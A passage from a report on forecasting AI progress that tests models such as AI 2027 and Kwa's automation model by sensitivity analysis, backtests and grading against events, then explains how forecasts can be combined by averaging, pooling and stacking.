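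A curve that predicts METR's horizons may still be a poor guide to how AI performs on other work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks rarely penalize mistakes and never involve working with others. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in the November update, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Naam estimates from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts, though that is a short period.

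Limits are especially hard to estimate in advance. A logistic curve falls below the exponential it started from by H/K, the horizon as a fraction of its limit. At 10% of the limit the shortfall is only 10%, which nobody could detect when a single horizon estimate may be off by a factor of two. The shortfall reaches a factor of two only at the inflection point, where the horizon is half its limit. If the horizon starts out doubling every four months, it goes from 10% of the limit to 50% in about 13 months, so a forecaster would have little warning.

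*AI 2027* used judgment to set an upper limit of 2.0 on AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. When a critic fitted a logistic curve to the scores, its limit was about 0.5, close to what AI had already achieved. That limit made no sense, because METR's reference solutions score 1.0 and *AI 2027* puts the best human performance at 1.5. *AI 2027* reported that any limit from 1.75 to 2.25 gave similar dates, but the critic pointed out that with a limit of 1.4, AI would never match the best human. The right limit could not be determined from the scores, so *AI 2027* had to rely on knowledge of the tasks.

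## Testing the models by sensitivity analysis and against later events

A model can match past data and still forecast badly, so forecasters test it in three other ways. Sensitivity analysis changes one input or assumption and recalculates the forecast. It shows which assumptions affect the forecast most, but not whether they are true. A backtest fits the model to early data and checks its predictions against later data that the modeler held back. It can expose bad equations, but only under conditions that have already occurred. Grading compares a published forecast with what happened afterwards. The forecaster cannot have adjusted the forecast to fit the outcome, but a wrong date alone doesn't show whether the inputs, the equations or bad luck caused the error.

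### Which assumptions move the dates

The AI Futures Model is most sensitive to whether successive doublings of time horizon get easier. According to Kwa's METR note, this assumption can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In a narrower test, which the AI Futures Project reported in December 2025, Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating trend with an exponential one and kept his own values for everything else. This delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he also assumed that the horizon doubled every four months, as it recently had, the date became 2030. Kokotajlo was unsure that the other values should stay fixed, because someone who changes the type of curve may also change their estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs.

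Kwa's model depends less on any single number. Raising the difficulty exponent, β, or the slowness of automation, 1/v, delays 99% automation the most, but the median date is still only 2034 with β at 0.9. The median reaches 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6, the value at which going from 50% to 73% automation takes 37 times as much effective compute. Labor's share of the returns to research hardly matters, because automation multiplies labor and the schedule multiplies compute. Research therefore speeds up whichever input counts for more. Labor's share would matter a great deal if compute stopped growing.

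Changing one parameter at a time can miss how the parameters' effects combine. The table uses a simplified version of Kwa's model with α = 0.2 and ζ = 0.7. This version leaves out AI's help with research and keeps compute and labor growing at their January 2026 rates. The table shows how many years the automation fraction, f, takes to rise from 0.4 to 0.99.

| | β = 0.3 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/v = 1.5 | 2.4 years | 3.9 years |
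| 1/v = 4.2 | 6.2 years | 11.5 years |

Raising β alone adds about a year and a half, and raising 1/v alone adds nearly four years. Raising both adds nine years, more than the sum of the separate effects, because slow automation requires more software progress and a high β makes each further step harder. Kwa's analysis fixes one parameter and draws the others at random, so it averages over such combinations without showing them separately. Kwa notes, however, that the date would fall after 2036 only if both parameters were high.

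Sensitivity analysis also does not address structural uncertainty, because changing parameter values cannot add a variable that the modeler left out. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* had no input for experiment compute, so varying its parameters could not have revealed that this omission made the forecast about a year too early. Finding such errors requires changing the equations. Kwa tried several variations of one model and concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. But these variations share most of their assumptions, so their agreement is limited evidence.

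### What a backtest can reach

Kwa wanted to test the model on data from before 2026 but decided this was probably not feasible. AI did very little research before 2025, and the model is mainly about what happens when AI does a lot of it.

With α = 0.2, the equations imply that AI made research about 2% faster in 2024 if it could do 10% of research tasks then, and 11% faster in January 2026 if it could do 40%. Estimates of software progress are far too imprecise to reveal speedups this small, so the historical record would look much the same if the automation term were wrong or missing.

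Other parts of a coupled model can be tested against more evidence. A forecaster can fit trends in spending and chip prices to data up to 2022, then compare the projections with data from later years. A forecaster can also test the link between effective compute and test scores by fitting it to older AI systems and predicting the scores of newer ones.

The automation curve may soon be testable too. Kwa suggests repeating uplift studies over time and giving older AI systems the tasks that people now give to newer ones. Suppose AI can do 20% of research tasks at the start of a year in which effective compute grows 13x. Under Kwa's equations, uplift rises from 1.25x to about 1.5x by the end of the year if 1/v is 4.2, and to 2.4x if 1/v is 1.5. Studies accurate to within 20% could distinguish these two outcomes.

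Another partial test is to rerun an old model with actual inputs. Newer data on compute and algorithms bring the Full Takeoff Model's date forward by roughly a decade, which shows how much the old date depended on the inputs. The test can't confirm the model's equations until the milestone arrives.

A modeler can also run the equations backwards in time, as the critic of *AI 2027* did with its speed-up formula. Even if a model passes all these tests, the feedback between its parts remains untested, because no past period contains much of that feedback.

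### Grading the inputs

Forecasts of inputs can be checked sooner than forecasts of AGI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error in Cotra's 2020 forecast of effective compute to software efficiency. Over five years, the software error was a factor of about 65. Physical compute grew 3.6x a year instead of the 2.8x that Cotra's forecast implied, which compounds to an error of a factor of 3.6 over the same period.

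In quotations collected by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, Cotra called the hardware price forecasts the "most likely to be knowably mistaken", but had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Cotra forecast that hardware prices would halve every 2.5 years, which is close to the two-year doubling of price performance that Pilz and colleagues found for 2017–2021. Most of that period came before the forecast, so the comparison is a weak test.

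The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts for the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included questions about similar inputs. Hadshar and the institute then put the participants' answers into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which resembles Cotra's but derives the compute requirement from how AI performance improves with scale. In the table, the tournament's ranges are 90% intervals, and Epoch AI's are 80% intervals based on past trends.

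| Input or result | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of software efficiency | 1.2–1.6x | 1.4–1.7x | 1.6–4.5x |
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million in 2024 | $60 million in 2024 | $60 million in 2023 |
| Yearly growth of that cost | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |
| Median date of transformative AI in the model | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 |

The tournament's software forecasts now look far too low, as all of them fall below 2x, the lower end of Epoch AI's 2026 interval. The question concerned image classifiers, the same narrow source of evidence that had misled Cotra. Some participants also doubted that the rapid gains of earlier years could continue.

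Spending growth accounts for slightly more of the gap in dates than software does. The forecasts of it run to 2050, so nobody can grade them fully yet, but they already look doubtful. At 11% a year, a $35 million training run would cost about $530 million in 2050, or 1% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. (Only part of that budget goes into any one training run.)

The forecasters' direct estimates were much lower than the models' results, even when the models used the forecasters' own inputs. With the superforecasters' inputs, the Direct Approach model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, and Cotra's model gives 35%. Asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance at 3.75%, with transformative AI defined as world economic growth above 15% in a year. The experts' inputs implied 65% in the Direct Approach model, but their direct estimate was 16%. Both groups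 evidently doubted the models' equations, or believed that the economy would respond slowly even if the necessary compute were available.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports known outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on those 38 questions, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

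### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions for its forecasters to calculate how fast events moved relative to the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
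| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | central run of the model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Uplift in AI software research | rising during 2025 | well behind |
| Compute | rising during 2025 | mostly on pace |

The time horizon was on pace only when compared with a typical run of the model. It advanced at 0.66 times the pace in the erroneous graph that the forecasters originally shared.

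Other forecasters made similar errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a survey whose respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% at the end of 2025, but the best system scored 81%. The respondents also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

The overall pace depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gives 58–66%, while the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned compute, which was mostly on pace. The AI Futures Project preferred averaging by category because it considered compute less informative than direct measures of capability. That argument is reasonable, but the forecasters were choosing how to grade their own work.

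Another problem is that the low grade for uplift combines slow progress with a mistaken baseline. *AI 2027* came out before METR published the trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. The AI Futures Project later decided that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high, and that uplift in late 2025 was about where it had originally placed early 2025. If a forecaster thinks uplift is 1.3x and predicts 1.6x by the end of the year, but it actually rises from 1.1x to 1.3x, then uplift appears not to have grown when measured from the forecaster's starting point, even though two thirds of the predicted increase has occurred.

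In August 2026, the AI Futures Project revised its estimate of the overall pace to roughly 70–90%, depending on the measures and averaging method. It now estimated public and internal uplift separately and still found uplift far behind the other measures. Its largest error was predicting that AI would become more prominent in public opinion, which the chosen survey did not show. It also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. The dropped benchmarks included SWE-bench, where the result had been disappointing, so part of the apparent improvement since February may come from the change in measures.

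The scenario's predictions for the end of 2026 have also had mixed results. It predicted that the leading company would be earning $55 billion a year, and Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was already equivalent to $46 billion a year. A typical run of the timelines model predicted an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, but in November 2026 METR estimated that even the 50% horizon was only about one working week. The scenario also predicted that AI would speed up software research 1.9-fold. METR's estimate for Anthropic, described earlier, is close to that, but Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up.

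Kokotajlo also used the pace to make forecasts. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This extrapolation is weaker than the grading itself because *AI 2027* predicted that most of the acceleration would come after AI had automated coding, and being somewhat behind before then is little evidence about the speed of the later stage. The February report also said that growth in compute and labor could slow. Allowing for this moved the scenario's takeoff from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

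### How revisions moved the coding forecast

The largest change in the group's forecasts came from correcting the model. With every parameter at its median, the *AI 2027* model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially, and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. A superhuman coder is a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. The December 2025 model predicted December 2031, three to five years later. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference.

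| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before full coding automation | about 2 years |
| Revised parameters, mostly for time horizon | about 1 year |
| Slower assumed growth of compute and labor | about 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input | about 1 year |

The first row includes both the correction for diminishing returns to research described earlier and a bug in how the old model filled in uplift between the present and the superhuman coder. The bug accounted for half of the reduction in early uplift. In the breakdown, only 0.6 years comes from measured time horizons growing more slowly than the old model predicted, and even that figure leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at the 50% level.

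These revisions give a rough idea of how much uncertainty the old model left out. The new model gives only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date, compared with 50% in the old model. Lifland had partly allowed for such mistakes. In April 2025 his own median was 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he suspected that the model had unknown flaws.

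News reports exaggerated how much the forecasters' personal views had changed. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that several articles compared the year the group had considered most likely, 2027, with a new median. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the median can be years later than the most likely year. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035.

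Earlier changes had been much larger. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. Lifland's moved from 2060 to 2050 in 2022 after he badly underestimated progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Kokotajlo's medians for 2018 and early 2020 are later reconstructions from probabilities he gave for 2040, which limits the comparison.

### Whether the economy has left its old path

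Models such as GATE also predict changes that should appear in national statistics. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* presents its Takeoff Tracker, which follows 12 indicators and is updated monthly. They include real interest rates, capital's share of income, the share of computers and software in the capital stock, and growth in output, productivity and electricity generation.

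The test compares recent values with what ordinary fluctuations could produce:

1. For each indicator, the researchers fit a straight trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. They allow for fluctuations that persist from one period to the next.
2. They simulate many artificial histories from this trend and refit it to each one, to account for uncertainty about the trend itself.
3. They simulate values after 2019, assuming that the indicator fluctuates around the level its trend had reached in 2010.
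4. They compare the indicator's latest one-year average with the simulations. A value between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild evidence of takeoff, and a higher one counts as strong evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against.

The lab rated seven indicators neutral, three mild and two strong, and saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff". It rated growth in output and productivity neutral. The two indicators it rated strong were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets.

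The two indicators with strong results continued to rise as they had before. They score highly because the third step holds the trend flat after 2010. Suppose a share of income has risen steadily by 0.2 percentage points a year. By 2026 it is 3.2 points above its 2010 level, and if it normally fluctuates by about one point, the test counts this as strong evidence of takeoff. The researchers deliberately designed the test to count the persistence of a trend as evidence. The tracker therefore tests whether an indicator is high compared with 2010, not whether it has departed from its old trend.

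Some high readings would also occur by chance. If nothing had changed since 2010, we would expect about 2.4 of the 12 indicators to reach the mild level or higher, and 0.6 to reach the strong level. Five actually reached at least the mild level, and two of those reached the strong level. The excess is hard to interpret because several indicators measure related things and would tend to rise together.

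The tracker is most useful for testing models that predict rapid growth across the whole economy. The 23% growth that GATE's default simulation predicts for 2027 would be unmistakable. The tracker is much less useful for testing the laboratory simulations, in which software could improve very quickly for some time before output responds. Economists also disagree about what a takeoff would look like. William Nordhaus, who proposed six indicators of an economic singularity in 2021, expected the ratio of capital to output to rise. The Stanford researchers left that indicator out because they think the ratio might eventually fall as each machine produces more.

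### The case for independent validation

The forecasters themselves have done most of the testing described here. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, argue that this is not good enough for models that influence policy and investment. Single teams or individuals produced most of the influential models. Outsiders have not systematically reproduced their results, looked for coding errors or tried other assumptions. The report recommends that independent institutions do all of this and compare the models' predictions with events as evidence accumulates. It wants several kinds of institution involved, including universities and government bodies, so that the work does not depend on one funder or on the companies whose future the models predict. (Language models drafted most of the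 report's text, under the direction of RAND's researchers, who checked and revised it.)

The history of *AI 2027* supports the proposal. One outside critic, working in his spare time, found mistakes that the forecasters and their reviewers had missed. Independent graders could also choose the measures, baselines and method of averaging before the results come in. Depending on those choices, the February grading could have reported anything from 58% to 84%.

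Outside review would leave at least two problems. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI is a one-time event, so nobody has a record of predicting it, and that accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to it. Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Gordon Moore described his projection for computer chips as more or less self-fulfilling, because companies invested to keep up with it. If forecasts of rapid AI progress attract money for chips, later growth in compute is partly a result of the forecasts, and a grader who treats that growth as independent confirmation will give the forecasts too much credit.

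## Why combining forecasts can reduce error

Testing has not yet shown which model of AI progress forecasts best, and the outcomes that would settle it may come too late to be useful. A forecaster can still pick one model, or can combine the forecasts of several into a single forecast, called an ensemble. Whether combining helps depends mainly on how similar the models' errors are.

### Errors that cancel

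Suppose n models forecast the same quantity. Each is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero over many forecasts, and its errors have variance s². The errors of any two models have correlation r. The error of the simple average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Its variance is therefore the sum of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r·s², all divided by n²:

[n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²]/n² = s²·[r + (1 − r)/n].

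The term (1 − r)/n comes from errors the models do not share, and it shrinks as the number of models grows, while r stays the same.

| Number of models | Variance at r = 0.2 | Variance at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00s² | 1.00s² |
| 2 | 0.60s² | 0.90s² |
| 5 | 0.36s² | 0.84s² |
| 20 | 0.24s² | 0.81s² |
| unlimited | 0.20s² | 0.80s² |

The typical error is the square root of the variance, so averaging five models cuts the typical error by 40% when the correlation between their errors is 0.2, but by only 8% when it is 0.8.

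*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of combining forecasts to Francis Galton, who studied 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a competition in 1906. The middle guess was within nine pounds of the true weight. Combining forecasting models seldom works as well, because the models usually rely on overlapping data and similar methods.

The formula shows why adding a model from a different family can reduce error more than adding another version of the same model. Suppose two models from one family have r = 0.8, so their average has variance 0.90s². Adding a third version with the same correlation lowers the variance to 0.87s². Adding an equally accurate model from another family, whose errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with those of the first two, lowers it to 0.60s². That model would help more than the third version even if its typical error were 1.6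 times as large as that of the others.

However, models from different families do not always have a low r, because they can share inputs. For example, GATE and the Full Takeoff Model both use Cotra's biological comparisons.

Averaging also cannot remove a bias that all the models share. If every model's dates are five years too late on average, the ensemble's dates will be too, however many models it includes. Biases in opposite directions cancel, but Cotra's model and the Full Takeoff Model both assumed far too little software progress, so averaging them would have kept most of the error.

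Events that no forecaster could have foreseen set another lower limit on the error. In *Combining Forecasts*, Elliott and Liao (2025) separate these common shocks from avoidable mistakes in forecasts of US economic output from 1968 to 2019. Even after they removed an estimate of the common shocks, the errors of every pair of forecasters were positively correlated, most of them strongly.

### Optimal weights and why they disappoint

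A simple average treats all models alike, though some are more accurate than others. In 1969, J. M. Bates and the economist Clive Granger derived the weights that minimize the error variance of two unbiased forecasts. If the errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation r, the weight on the first forecast is

w₁ = (s₂² − r·s₁·s₂)/(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂),

and the second gets 1 − w₁. In the next table, one model has a typical error of 2 years and the other 4 years.

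| r | Weight on the better model | Typical error, optimal weights | Typical error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 86% | 1.9 years | 2.4 years |
| 0.5 | 100% | 2.0 years | 2.6 years |
| 0.8 | 133% | 1.8 years | 2.9 years |

In the last row, the worse model gets a weight of −33%. Its errors usually have the same sign as the better model's but are larger, so the better forecast probably lies between the truth and the worse forecast. If the better model forecasts 2032 and the worse one 2038, the optimal combination is 2030.

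These weights are optimal only if the forecaster knows s₁, s₂ and r. In practice, forecasters estimate them from past errors, and the estimated weights often do worse than equal weights. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is that a short record gives poor estimates of the weights, and *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) supports this with simulations. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), an estimated weight is often further from the true optimum than an equal weight.

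Elliott and Liao compare the error added by estimating weights with the error that better weights could remove. Under conditions favorable to estimation, estimating the weights for m models from T past forecasts raises the error variance by a fraction of about (m − 1)/T. Suppose two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 and one model's typical error is 10% larger than the other's. Perfect weights would reduce the variance by only about 1.2% compared with equal weights. Estimating the one free weight raises the variance by a fraction of about 1/T, so the forecaster would need more than 80 scored forecasts for estimated weights to outperform equal weights. If one model's typical error were twice the other's, far fewer would be enough.

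Elliott and Liao formed 6,648 groups of three economic forecasters who had made forecasts for more than 40 of the same periods. On new data, equal weights beat estimated weights in about half of the groups. The forecasters were about equally accurate, which left little to gain from estimating weights.

A compromise is to weight each model by the inverse of its average squared error and ignore the correlations. With typical errors of 2 and 4 years, the weights are 80% and 20%. At r = 0.2, the combined error is 1.93 years, compared with 1.91 for the optimal weights. Wang and colleagues report that in early comparisons, combinations that ignored correlations did better than those that tried to estimate them.

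Poor estimates of the weights may not fully explain the puzzle. Weights fitted to one period can become wrong when the economy or the technology changes, even if the forecaster had plenty of data. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that the usual tests cannot tell the methods apart, because errors in the underlying models are much larger than any difference due to the weights. If so, the puzzle is weaker evidence that estimated weights do harm, but forecasters still have little reason to estimate them.

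To weight models equally, forecasters must also decide what counts as one model. Suppose an ensemble contains four versions of one model, whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and a fifth, equally accurate model whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 with those of each version. Giving every model a fifth of the weight produces a combined error variance of 0.65s². Giving half the weight to the fifth model and splitting the rest equally among the four versions lowers it to 0.56s². This requires only a judgment about which models are near copies, not precise estimates of r.

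*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives a related result for probabilistic forecasts. Under a broad class of scoring rules, if all the models are equally good on average, the best fixed weights maximize the expected disagreement in the ensemble.

### Pooling two probabilities

Forecasters often want to combine probabilities instead of point estimates. Suppose one model gives a 60% chance that AI will automate coding by some date, and another gives 10%. The linear pool is the weighted average of these probabilities, which is 35% with equal weights.

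The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 60% means odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and 10% means odds of 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. The square root of their product is 0.41, which corresponds to a probability of about 29%. It responds much more strongly to extreme forecasts than the linear pool does. If the second model's probability falls from 10% to 0.1%, the linear pool still gives 30%, but the geometric mean gives about 4%.

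The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear pool. If exactly one model is right and each is equally likely to be that one, the laws of probability give 35%. The geometric mean of odds can also produce probabilities that do not add up to 100%. Suppose three experts forecast whether AI will automate coding before 2030, in the 2030s, or after the 2030s. Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives every period 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. A forecaster could rescale the results to 100%, but then the probability for one period would depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two separately.

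A reader of the essay replied with a simulation in which experts observe the same random process at different times, and nobody knows who looked last. Experts who looked later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts, so the geometric mean does better. Another reader imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so the linear pool gives an absurd one in 100. But a lone dissenter may also be the only person who has looked up the answer, and someone combining the forecasts can't tell which case applies from the numbers alone.

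Sometimes no average of the forecasts is right. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, find independent evidence against an event, and both move to 25%. Each expert's evidence divides the odds by three, so together the evidence divides them by nine. That gives a probability of 10%, while any average of the two forecasts is 25%.

Models of AI progress draw on much the same evidence and differ mostly in their assumptions. This is closer to the case where one model is roughly right and nobody knows which, so the linear pool is usually the better default for combining them.

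### Pooling whole distributions

A forecast of an arrival date normally gives a probability for every year. The linear pool averages the models' probabilities for each year. Quantile averaging instead averages the models' dates at each percentile, so the combined median is the average of their medians.

In an invented example, two models give bell-shaped forecasts, one centered on 2030 and the other on 2040, each with a standard deviation of two years.

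| | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2035 | 2035 |
| Standard deviation | 5.4 years | 2 years |
| 80% interval | 2028–2042 | 2032–2038 |
| Chance of arrival before 2030 | 25% | 0.6% |
| Chance of arrival within a year of 2035 | 2% | 38% |

The linear pool keeps both peaks, while the quantile average puts a single peak at a date that is very unlikely under both models. The linear pool is wider because its variance is the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their means. Here the variance is 4 + 25 = 29, so the standard deviation is 5.4.

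Whether the extra width helps depends on how well the models express their own uncertainty. A model is calibrated if events to which it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. A calibrated model's range already allows for its errors, so adding the disagreement between models counts some of the same uncertainty twice. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) cites a proof that a linear pool of two calibrated forecasts is too wide. (Identical forecasts are an exception, since there is no disagreement to add.)

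If the models are overconfident, the extra width of a linear pool can correct for it. This may well apply to AI, given how much uncertainty the *AI 2027* timelines model left out. But pooling widens the forecast only when the models disagree. If they are all overconfident about nearly the same date, the pool will be too.

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, advise choosing a combination method according to why the models disagree. They recommend the linear pool when the models describe different possible futures, and quantile averaging when the models give noisy estimates of the same thing, because it averages out the noise.

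They tested this advice on simulated epidemics. When two models assumed lasting immunity and two assumed that immunity fades, the linear pool forecast total cases better in 84% of simulated outcomes than the quantile average, which put a peak between the two possible results. Fading immunity hardly affected the height of the first wave, so the models' forecasts of peak cases differed mainly because of their assumed transmission rates. When the true rate was the average of those assumptions, quantile averaging did better in 71% of outcomes. The simulated truth always lay within the range of the models' assumptions, so both methods probably looked better than they would in practice.

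For AI forecasts, this suggests using both methods. Several estimates of how fast time horizons are doubling are all based on METR's tasks and differ mostly by noise, so a forecaster could average their quantiles. A linear pool is better for combining a model in which scarce compute stops an acceleration with one in which it doesn't, because the two models describe different futures.

Quantile averaging also fails when a model gives some probability to a milestone never arriving. If that probability is 20%, the model has no 90th-percentile date to average. An equally weighted linear pool of this model and one in which arrival is certain gives a 10% chance that the milestone never arrives.

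Evidence from other fields is divided on whether it is better to average probabilities or quantiles. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) found that quantile averages did better on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, examined 49 studies of expert judgment and found that quantile averaging produced narrow but less accurate ranges. In 28 of the studies, those ranges would fail a standard calibration test.

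More elaborate methods adjust the width of a linear pool. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes two: one narrows or widens each model's forecast before pooling, and the other reshapes the pooled result. Forecasters normally use past outcomes to set the size of these adjustments. Trimming, which doesn't need past outcomes, drops the highest and lowest probabilities at each date and averages the rest. When Howerton and colleagues added a model with an extreme assumption, a trimmed linear pool beat the untrimmed one in 69% of outcomes for peak cases. But trimming can also remove the one model that is right about an unusual future.

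### Bayesian model averaging and stacking

If forecasters have enough data, they can set the weights in a linear pool by a formal rule. Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the true one. Forecasters calculate this by multiplying each model's prior probability by the probability that the model gave to the observed data, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Stacking instead chooses the weights that would have given the combined forecast the best score on data not used to fit the models.

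The difference matters most when none of the models is true. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* with observations from a bell curve centered on 3.4. The eight candidate models have the right shape but are centered on the whole numbers from 1 to 8, so all of them are wrong.

The model centered on 3 is slightly closer to the truth than the one centered on 4, so each observation typically multiplies the odds in its favor by about 1.1. After 50 observations the odds are about 150 to 1, and after 100 they are about 22,000 to 1. Bayesian model averaging treats being the least wrong as evidence of being true, so it gives nearly all the weight to a model whose forecasts are always 0.4 too low. Stacking gives roughly 60% of the weight to the model centered on 3 and 40% to the one centered on 4, because that mixture predicts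 better than either model alone.

Duplicate models cause a similar problem. After 15 observations, the model centered on 4 typically has a Bayesian weight of about 18%. If the list contained ten copies of it, each with the same prior as every other model, their combined weight would be about 69% on the same data. Exact copies don't change a stacked forecast, since they add nothing to the mixture. A Bayesian forecaster can correct for duplicates by dividing one model's prior among them, but has to recognize them first. That could be hard with AI forecasts, where teams often borrow one another's equations and parameters.

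Bayesian weights can also depend on choices that hardly affect a model's predictions. Suppose the data put a parameter between −1 and 1, and the modeler's prior ranged from about −10 to 10. Yao and colleagues point out that widening the prior to range from −100 to 100 would leave the estimate almost unchanged but make the model about ten times less probable. In one of their simulations, the list did include the true model, and stacking found it with enough data, but Bayesian averaging performed poorly because of the priors on the parameters.

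The methods also need different data. Bayesian averaging works with few observations, but its weights are then mostly determined by the priors. It also requires every model to assign probabilities to the same observed data, and a simulation that produces only a date for full automation doesn't do this. Stacking needs a series of outcomes that each model has forecast without being fitted to them. Yao and colleagues found that with fewer than about five observations per parameter, their estimates of accuracy on unseen data were poor and the weights were unstable. At that ratio, Kwa's model would need 40 observations for its 8 parameters, and the AI Futures Model would need 165 for its 33.

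Even that many near-term outcomes might not produce the right weights for the long term, because they would come from a period when people still do most of the research.

### The case against combining

One objection to combining forecasts is that it dilutes the best model. In the earlier example, the better model alone had a typical error of 2 years, while an equal average had a typical error of 2.4 years at r = 0.2. An equal average of two unbiased models beats the better one only if the worse model's typical error is less than about 1.5 times the better model's when r is 0.2, or about 1.1 times when r is 0.8.

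Anyone who knows which model is better should use that knowledge. Elliott and Liao find that when equal weighting performs worst relative to the alternatives, the best alternative is usually to discard some forecasts and average the rest equally, which is simpler than estimating a precise weight for each model.

Forecasters often do not know which model is better. Whatever the models' biases and correlations, the squared error of their average forecast equals the average of their squared errors minus the variance of their forecasts, so it is never larger than their average squared error. If two models forecast 2030 and 2040 and the event happens in 2032, their squared errors are 4 and 64, which average 34. The average forecast, 2035, has a squared error of 9. The first model had a smaller error, but a forecaster choosing at random would have been equally likely to pick the second.

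Combining forecasts can also mix incompatible assumptions. Suppose one model predicts that compute will grow 10-fold and software efficiency 1,000-fold, while another predicts the reverse. Both predict that effective compute will grow 10,000-fold. Averaging their forecasts of compute and software gives 505-fold for each, which implies that effective compute will grow about 255,000-fold, far more than either model predicts. Averaging parameters is equally risky, because a model with σ halfway between a value below 1 and one above 1 may behave like neither original.

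Pooling complete simulation runs avoids this problem. The forecaster draws half of the ensemble from each model and never combines numbers from different runs, so every simulated future follows one model's equations. The models still have to forecast the same event under the same conditions. An average of the dates for the Automated Coder and for 99% automation of AI research would not be a forecast of either. The forecaster should not pool a forecast that assumes steady growth in compute with one that assumes a slowdown without stating how likely each condition is.

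A combined forecast can also hide a disagreement worth resolving. An equal-weight linear pool gives 35% when one model gives 60% and the other 10%, and also when both give 35%. Research on the difference between the models could move the forecast by 25 percentage points in either direction in the first case, but would not change it in the second. If the models differ only in whether time horizons follow an exponential or a hyperbolic curve, another year of METR's measurements might do more to settle the question than any choice of weights.

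Publishing the separate forecasts and their main assumptions along with the combined one shows such disagreements and whether they matter for a particular decision. If a government would fund the same safety research at a 10% chance as at 60%, it can act without settling which model is right. If it would fund the research only at 60%, it can use the pooled 35% to decide now, but it also has good reason to pay for studies that could show which model is right.

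## How combined forecasts have scored in other fields

Forecasters in business, public health and climate science have combined models for decades. In some of these fields, outcomes are known within weeks, so researchers can compare the accuracy of thousands of combined forecasts with that of the individual models.

### Business and economic data

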